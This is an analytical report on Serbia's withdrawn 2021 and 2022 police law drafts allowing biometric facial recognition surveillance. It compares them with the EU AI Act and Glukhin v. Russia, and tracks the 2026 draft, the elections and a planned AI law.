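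In December 2022 a group of European parliamentarians wrote to Brnabić. European Western Balkans reports that they warned her that biometric surveillance was unacceptable and prohibited in the EU, but does not name the signatories or quote a specific request.

These letters expressed their signatories' views, not those of the whole Parliament. The same is true of an amendment that von Cramon proposed on 29 April 2022 to a resolution on Serbia. Parltrack's *Activities of Viola VON CRAMON-TAUBADEL related to 2021/2249(INI)* records that she wanted Parliament to express concern about Serbia's growing dependence on Chinese defence equipment and technology, including Huawei's "mass surveillance system in Belgrade".

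The full European Parliament adopted another resolution on Serbia on 10 May 2023, by 508 votes to 76 with 37 abstentions. The official summary, the European Parliament's *2022 Commission Report on Serbia* (2023), covers subjects from media freedom to Chinese investment but does not mention biometric surveillance, though the full resolution may. In a later resolution, the European Parliament (2025) included a recital listing "mass surveillance" among the forms of repression that protesters had faced since late 2024, but the recital does not specify facial recognition.

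Other international bodies addressed the technology in general. In January 2021, the Council of Europe issued guidelines that set conditions for using facial recognition and, as Ružić notes, stressed the role of data protection authorities. In June, the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in publicly accessible spaces. In September, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights recommended a moratorium, which could allow later use under stricter rules. SHARE Foundation cited the EU and UN appeals to the ministry. In *Round two of the battle against mass biometric surveillance*, it also demanded a moratorium, although its objection to the technology was permanent.

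Amnesty sent its comments on 26 January 2023, a month after the government withdrew the second draft. The comments could still have influenced the next version, since Brnabić had met civil society groups that month to discuss the disputed provisions.

### Was it already illegal in the EU?

The parliamentarians' reported claim was wrong for December 2022. The EU had strict data protection rules that limited police use of facial recognition, but it had no general ban. The European Commission had proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021, and in October 2022 Gikay (2022) described the proposal's position on real-time identification by police as still controversial. Statewatch's *EU*, an appeal from May 2022, was still urging members of the European Parliament to ban biometric mass surveillance. SHARE Foundation and Politiscope (2023) wrote to two parliamentary committees on 18 April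 to ask for a general ban, and used Belgrade's Huawei cameras as an argument for it.

The final Act, Regulation 2024/1689, does ban police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, but Article 5 contains exceptions. The ban has applied since February 2025. It does not bind Serbia, which is a candidate for EU membership, but Serbia would have to align its laws before joining. The 2022 proposals for live searches differed from the Act in several ways:

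| | AI Act | 2022 draft and accompanying documents |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects | Listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any offence prosecuted ex officio, or a preparatory offence |
| Missing people | Any missing person, as well as victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation | Only missing victims of offences prosecuted ex officio |
| Threats | Imminent threats to life or physical safety, and genuine threats of a terrorist attack | No separate ground |
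| Limits on each use | Specific person, time and area | Locations or persons set out in security profiles |
| Approval | Court or independent authority, in advance except in urgent cases | No clear requirement |

The draft would have failed the EU's AI Act mainly because it covered too wide a range of offences and did not clearly require independent approval. It was narrower than the Act on missing people, since the Act lets EU countries allow police to use live facial recognition to search for a missing pensioner with dementia even if nobody has committed a crime against him.

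A redrafted Serbian law could fix these defects and still allow live facial recognition. In a BIRN study covered by Biometric Update's *Serbia's surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit*, civil society groups warned that the Act may not be enough to stop digital surveillance from growing in Serbia.

The Act treats searches of stored footage more leniently, classing them as high-risk rather than banning them outright. It still forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. Police looking for a particular suspect must seek approval within 48 hours, except when first identifying a potential suspect. These rules do not apply yet. The semi-automated searches in the 2022 proposals might have met them with fairly small changes. The 72-hour store of everyone's facial photographs would have faced a separate problem under EU data protection law,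 which lets police process biometric data only when strictly necessary.

### What *Glukhin v. Russia* adds

Serbia is already bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights first ruled on police facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* on 4 July 2023, after Serbia had withdrawn both drafts. In 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found images of him online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration.

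The European Court found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and freedom of expression. It did not rule out all facial recognition, but said that the police need detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially for live use. It gave weight to the fact that Glukhin had protested peacefully and endangered nobody. It also strongly doubted that the Russian law was good enough, because the law did not limit the purposes of facial recognition or whom the police could target.

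The 2022 Serbian draft would have done somewhat better than the Russian law in Glukhin's case, since it named purposes and the companion data law limited storage. It would not have allowed a facial recognition search over a misdemeanour like his. But the Court also looked for authorisation procedures, supervision and remedies, and the draft was weak on authorisation. The Court would probably also have objected that the two types of search were defined in an impact assessment that the ministry could rewrite. Even under a well-drafted law, the Court could have ruled against some searches, because it also asks whether the police needed such an intrusive method in the particular case.

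The judgment is also relevant to the complaints from Niš. Glukhin could not prove directly that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or notify him. The Court accepted his account partly because nobody had offered another explanation for how the police had identified him so quickly.

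## Why were both drafts withdrawn, and what has happened since?

Serbia's leaders withdrew both drafts while opponents were threatening protests, but did not concede either time that the police should do without facial recognition. In 2021 President Vučić objected to passing the law so close to elections. In 2022 Prime Minister Brnabić promised more consultation. The ministry's third draft, from April 2026, no longer lists facial recognition among the uses of police cameras, but parliament had apparently not adopted the draft by early December.

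### September 2021

The first draft appeared on the ministry's website in August 2021 without notice. Bojan Elek, a coordinator at the National Convention on the European Union (a network of civil society organisations that follows Serbia's accession talks), told the newspaper Danas that the government had planned only to amend the existing Law on Police. Civic Space Watch reported that the public debate in Belgrade, Novi Sad and Niš lasted five days and ended on 18 September.

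On 23 September Vulin announced that he was withdrawing the draft at Vučić's request. He plainly disagreed with the decision, which he called "my personal defeat". He also said that his opponents would now have to find another reason for "the blood on the streets of Belgrade", implying that they had planned to use the draft as a pretext for violence. He published no evidence of such a plan.

Vučić gave a different reason. European Western Balkans reports that he called the withdrawal a formal matter, because a law this important should not pass six months before elections, and said he had no idea what was in the draft. Serbia did vote in April 2022, which fits that timing, but the coming elections were already public knowledge in August, when the ministry published the text. The elections can explain why the government was nervous about a dispute, but not why it noticed the problem only five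 days after the debate closed.

The campaigners credited public pressure. EDRi's *Serbia withdraws a proposed Biometric Surveillance Bill following national and international pressure*, to which SHARE Foundation contributed, lists an online petition, a crowdfunding campaign, support from members of the European Parliament and more than 300 news articles over about two years. It also cites the Commissioner's two rejections of the ministry's impact assessments. Those rejections obstructed the camera project, but they explain the withdrawal poorly, since the ministry wanted a new law mainly because it lacked a legal basis.

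SHARE Foundation had an obvious interest in this account, and no official said the campaign had changed his mind. Still, Vulin's comments about protests, Vučić's comments about elections and the campaigners' account are all compatible. The most likely explanation is that Vučić did not want a fight over police powers during an election campaign, whatever he thought of the cameras.

SHARE Foundation's *Draft withdrawal a step towards moratorium on biometric surveillance* called for a moratorium and for a broad public debate before any new draft. The government never announced a moratorium, but the ministry met with civil society before it published the second draft, which may be why the 2022 text was somewhat better.

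### December 2022

Brnabić ordered the second withdrawal on Monday, 26 December 2022, while the extended consultation was still open. In a statement reproduced by the Belgrade Centre for Human Rights (2022), the government linked the decision to her talks with "relevant organizations" over the previous few days and promised further work on the draft "through broad consultation".

Elections are a much weaker explanation this time. The next parliamentary election took place a year later, and nobody had yet called it. Commentators looked for other reasons:

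- **Protests.** European Western Balkans wrote that citizens, civil society groups and opposition parties had threatened mass protests unless the government backed down. Opponents had already gathered in Pionirski Park in Belgrade.
- **The European parliamentarians' letter.** European Western Balkans suggested that this was "perhaps" the reason.
- **Tactics.** Marinika Tepić, who led the parliamentary group of the opposition party SSP, thought the government was retreating temporarily. Opposition politicians argued that it would not give up the law because it already had the equipment and was training people to use it.

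The threat of protests is the best-supported explanation, because the government had retreated from the first draft in similar circumstances. The letter may have added to the pressure, but the official statement did not mention it, and an earlier letter from five members of the European Parliament in April 2021 had not stopped the ministry from publishing the first draft that summer. Tepić was right that the withdrawal was not meant to be final, since the government said that work on the law would continue. Her colleagues' claim about training is harder to assess because they offered no documents.

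The protests also concerned many parts of the draft unrelated to cameras. Vladica Ilić of the Belgrade Centre for Human Rights objected to Article 15, which would have let the government order the police to ban movement in a public place if it decided that public order could not be protected otherwise. He pointed out that this would let politicians restrict a freedom that people need to protest against them. The draft would also have let the police detain anyone who did not respond to a summons, and it did not require them to record interrogations. Other critics feared warrantless entry into homes and the minister's power over the police director.

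Toskić Cvetinović recalled that civil society organisations had commented mostly on biometric surveillance. It was probably the largest single issue, but if Brnabić had removed it, many of the same people would still have opposed the draft.

### Talks about a withdrawn draft

Besides Brnabić's meeting with civil society groups in January 2023, ministry officials held several others on the 2022 draft and its accompanying laws between January and April, according to the National Convention on the European Union's *Joint Comments on the Draft Law on Internal Affairs*. These took place in the convention's working group on Chapter 24, the part of the accession talks that covers policing.

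In its January 2023 comments, Amnesty International described the draft as open for consultation, probably because the ministry was still holding talks on the text after the formal consultation had ended. Amnesty does not seem to have been commenting on a new draft.

The law disappeared from public view for a year and a half after April 2023, then returned as a condition of EU funding. In October 2024 the EU approved Serbia's Reform Agenda, a list of reforms that Serbia must carry out to receive money from the EU's Growth Plan for the Western Balkans. The list included a new Law on Internal Affairs, due by June 2025, which was supposed to make the police more independent of the minister during investigations and carry out international recommendations on preventing torture.

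The ministry set up a working group in November 2024 and gave it until 31 January 2025 to write the draft. Unlike the earlier talks, the group included only people from the ministry. In August 2025 the ministry invited the convention to consultations. The convention refused because it saw no point in discussing a new police law when the police were breaking the existing one every day.

The ministry finally held a public consultation from 3 to 24 April 2026. This met the formal minimum of 20 days but, because of weekends and Orthodox Easter, included only 14 working days. In that time the public was supposed to read almost 300 articles, plus a companion data law and a weapons law. The convention thought the ministry was hurrying because a one-year grace period for the EU money would run out in June.

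### Cameras in the 2026 draft

The draft's main article on street cameras is Article 57. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy (2026) reproduced it in its comments to the ministry. The article would let the police use an audio and video surveillance system in public places to:

- watch, record and photograph people, objects and events
- recognise vehicle licence plates
- detect misdemeanours.

Facial recognition is not on the list, and the article does not mention biometric data. By contrast, the article on surveillance systems in the first two drafts expressly provided for automatic processing of people's faces.

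The police could still use the surveillance systems of other public bodies, organisations and companies. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy wanted this limited to police work, but the ministry's wording did not include that condition. The centre also objected that the police would have to keep recordings for at least 30 days, with no maximum, although data protection law requires one. It proposed changing "at least" to "at most".

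The missing limit matters for facial recognition too, because the police can search old footage with software they buy later. The 2022 proposals would have required photographs with biometric features to be deleted after 72 hours. Under the 2026 draft, such photographs would not be created, but the police could keep ordinary recordings of the same people for much longer.

The companion data law has also changed. In separate comments of 20 April 2026, the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy welcomed the removal of the biometric surveillance provisions that had been most disputed in the 2022 version. It also found the new text shorter, better organised and clearer about the different purposes for which the police process data.

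The ministry did not explain its reasons for these changes in any detail. Its two-page explanation of the data law mentions earlier suggestions from the Commissioner's office and non-governmental organisations, but not what they were or how the ministry had acted on them. The 2023 talks may therefore have had some effect. EU money depended on the law, so the ministry may also have wanted to leave out a provision that had already caused two drafts to be withdrawn.

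### Could biometric searches still get in?

Article 57 neither authorises nor forbids facial recognition. The ministry might look for a legal basis in a few places.

The companion data law matters most, because Article 57 leaves further processing of the recordings to it. The removal of the *most disputed* provisions may have left other rules on biometric data in place. The police also hold suspects' photographs and fingerprints, for example, and will need rules for them. If those rules were loose enough, an officer might argue that they allowed him to compare a suspect's photograph with stored street footage. Such a comparison would be close to the semi-automated search in the 2022 proposals.

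Article 57 would also let the minister regulate how the police use the cameras. He could not lawfully introduce facial recognition by regulation, because data protection law requires a statute. But the ministry has interpreted vague wording too broadly before, when it relied on the existing police laws for the Huawei project.

Article 50 covers "targeted search measures". The Belgrade Centre for Human Rights' *Statement concerning the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2026) says that the police use these measures to collect a large amount of data about citizens, and that the rules still fall short of the Criminal Procedure Code. The centre did not connect them with facial recognition. It wanted parliament to regulate the measures in the Code instead of in a police law.

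The existing law is arguably more favourable to facial recognition than the 2026 draft. The biometric wording in the 2018 records law did not satisfy the Commissioner, but the ministry can still rely on it until parliament repeals it. A new data law without such wording would weaken the ministry's argument.

The companion draft has other defects that would make misuse harder to detect. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy complained that it never defines "passivisation", its word for some kind of restricted data processing. Three articles set minimum storage periods where they should set maximums. Article 28 lists measures for protecting data but leaves the details to the minister. The ministry declared that the draft was not meant to align with EU law, although the EU has both a general data protection regulation and a directive on police data. The centre would have preferred parliament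 to amend the Law on Personal Data Protection before adapting the police rules to it.

### What else the ministry changed

Facial recognition was not the only disputed part of the earlier drafts that the ministry revised:

| Issue | Earlier drafts | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's control of police work | Binding instructions to officers (2021) | General internal rules, with no power to decide how police handle an individual case |
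| Identification of officers | Codes instead of surnames (2021) | Surnames on uniforms |
| Weapons | Rubber bullets | No rubber bullets, but sound, flash and smoke projectiles |
| Bans on movement | Ordered by the minister on the government's instruction (2022) | Ordered by the minister for up to 15 days, with extensions |

The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy considered the draft better than its predecessors but not good enough to justify a whole new law. The ministry had still not published an analysis of what was wrong with the existing Law on Police.

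The ban on movement drew some of the strongest criticism. Under Article 46, the minister could impose it to restore public order after a "large-scale" disturbance and extend it for as long as he thought the reasons lasted. He would have to review it every seven days, but no court would be involved. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy proposed a limit of 48 hours, which the Supreme Court could extend by up to seven days. Such a ban could matter more to protesters than facial recognition, because it could keep everyone away from the protest site whether or not the police could identify them.

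The National Convention on the European Union also counted more than 60 provisions that left important matters to the minister. It found too little protection for the police department that investigates misconduct, and no duty to record interrogations. The Belgrade Centre for Human Rights objected to using pepper spray on people who resist only passively, for example by sitting down.

On 12 May the ministry published its report on the consultation, without a revised draft. According to the convention, the ministry had accepted few proposals, mostly by keeping more precise wording from the existing law.

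### Has parliament adopted the 2026 draft?

The ministry planned to have the whole package adopted by the end of June 2026. The weapons law passed. Parliament's Defence and Internal Affairs Committee supported it on 23 June (National Assembly of Serbia, *28th Sitting of the Defence and Internal Affairs Committee*, 2026) and considered the amendments on 8 July (National Assembly of Serbia, *29th Sitting of the Defence and Internal Affairs Committee*, 2026). Neither sitting's summary mentions a bill on internal affairs, which would normally go to the same committee.

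Parliament then passed 18 items in a session that ended on 10 July. Tanjug's *Serbian parliament concludes extraordinary session, passes all 18 agenda items* (2026) names four of them, including the weapons law but not the Law on Internal Affairs. That law could be among the other 14, but a new police law would have been one of the most important items on the agenda, so Tanjug would probably have named it. The draft most likely stalled between the consultation and parliament.

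Serbia held an early parliamentary election on 25 October. The Student List won 140 of the 250 seats, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Republička izborna komisija proglasila konačne rezultate izbora u Srbiji*. The list grew out of the protests that followed the deadly collapse of a railway station canopy in Novi Sad in November 2024. The new parliament met on 17 November, according to Rakic's *Serbia’s new parliament constituted* (2026), but the country still had no new government on 4 December. Jutarnji list's *Procurila imena četvero kandidata za premijersku poziciju u Srbiji* (2026) reported that several of the Student List's deputies hoped to form one by the end of the year, and *Poznata imena četiri kandidata Studentske liste za novog premijera Srbije* (2026) mentioned January as another possibility.

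There is therefore no government position on the 2026 draft yet. The Student List has said more about the police in general. Its election programme, described in *Studenti predstavili program od 11 tačaka* (2026), promised police reform, more transparent public institutions and a special police force to work for prosecutors. Jovo Bakić, a sociology professor from the list who wants to become interior minister, has called for vetting all ministry staff, according to Nova srpska politička misao. In *The 2026 Parliamentary Elections in Serbia*, Džihić (2026) names freeing the police and intelligence services from political control as a priority for the new government.

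None of this is a policy on facial recognition. The new deputies have good reason to distrust police surveillance, since many of their supporters were its likely targets. But a government that promises to fight organised crime may find the technology attractive once it controls the ministry.

### The planned AI law

Serbia is also preparing a law on artificial intelligence (AI), which could restrict police facial recognition even if the police law does not mention it. Parliament is supposed to pass the AI law by the end of 2026, again as a condition for Growth Plan money. In October, the law had only a working version and no official draft, according to Vreme's *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri*.

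Toskić Cvetinović told the magazine that the working version looked almost like a copy of the EU's AI Act but lacked some of its most important protections. She criticised the exemption for the defence sector and the weak guarantees for sensitive data, such as health records. She also did not consider the proposed AI agency independent, because the government would appoint its director and approve its budget.

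The AI law's effect on police cameras would depend on how closely its final text follows Article 5 of the EU Act. If Serbia copied that article in full, the police would need a further law before they could use the exceptions to its ban on live facial recognition, because those exceptions apply only where national law provides for them. An agency under the government's control could hardly count as the independent authority that may approve such use. If Serbia left out Article 5 or widened the exceptions, the AI law could instead provide the powers that the ministry failed to get in 2021 and 2022.

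### Surveillance since 2023

The withdrawals did not remove any cameras, and the police can still use the Huawei network for ordinary video surveillance. In July 2023, after both withdrawals, Ristić claimed that the ministry was actively using Griffeye. The claim is disputed, and it does not concern live searches through street cameras.

Surveillance of activists' phones is better documented. SHARE Foundation has published an analysis of data from devices seized from Serbian activists, which Amnesty International had examined first. The analysis covers Cellebrite UFED, a forensic tool for extracting data from locked phones. According to *Studentska lista* (2026), the Student List complained in October 2026 that police and prosecutors had not reacted when students were followed and their phones tapped. The same source also refers to a case involving the spyware Pegasus.

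Phone surveillance gives the police another way to find out who attends a protest, though it is not evidence that they have used facial recognition. It can also reveal whom a phone's owner has been talking to, which a street camera usually cannot.
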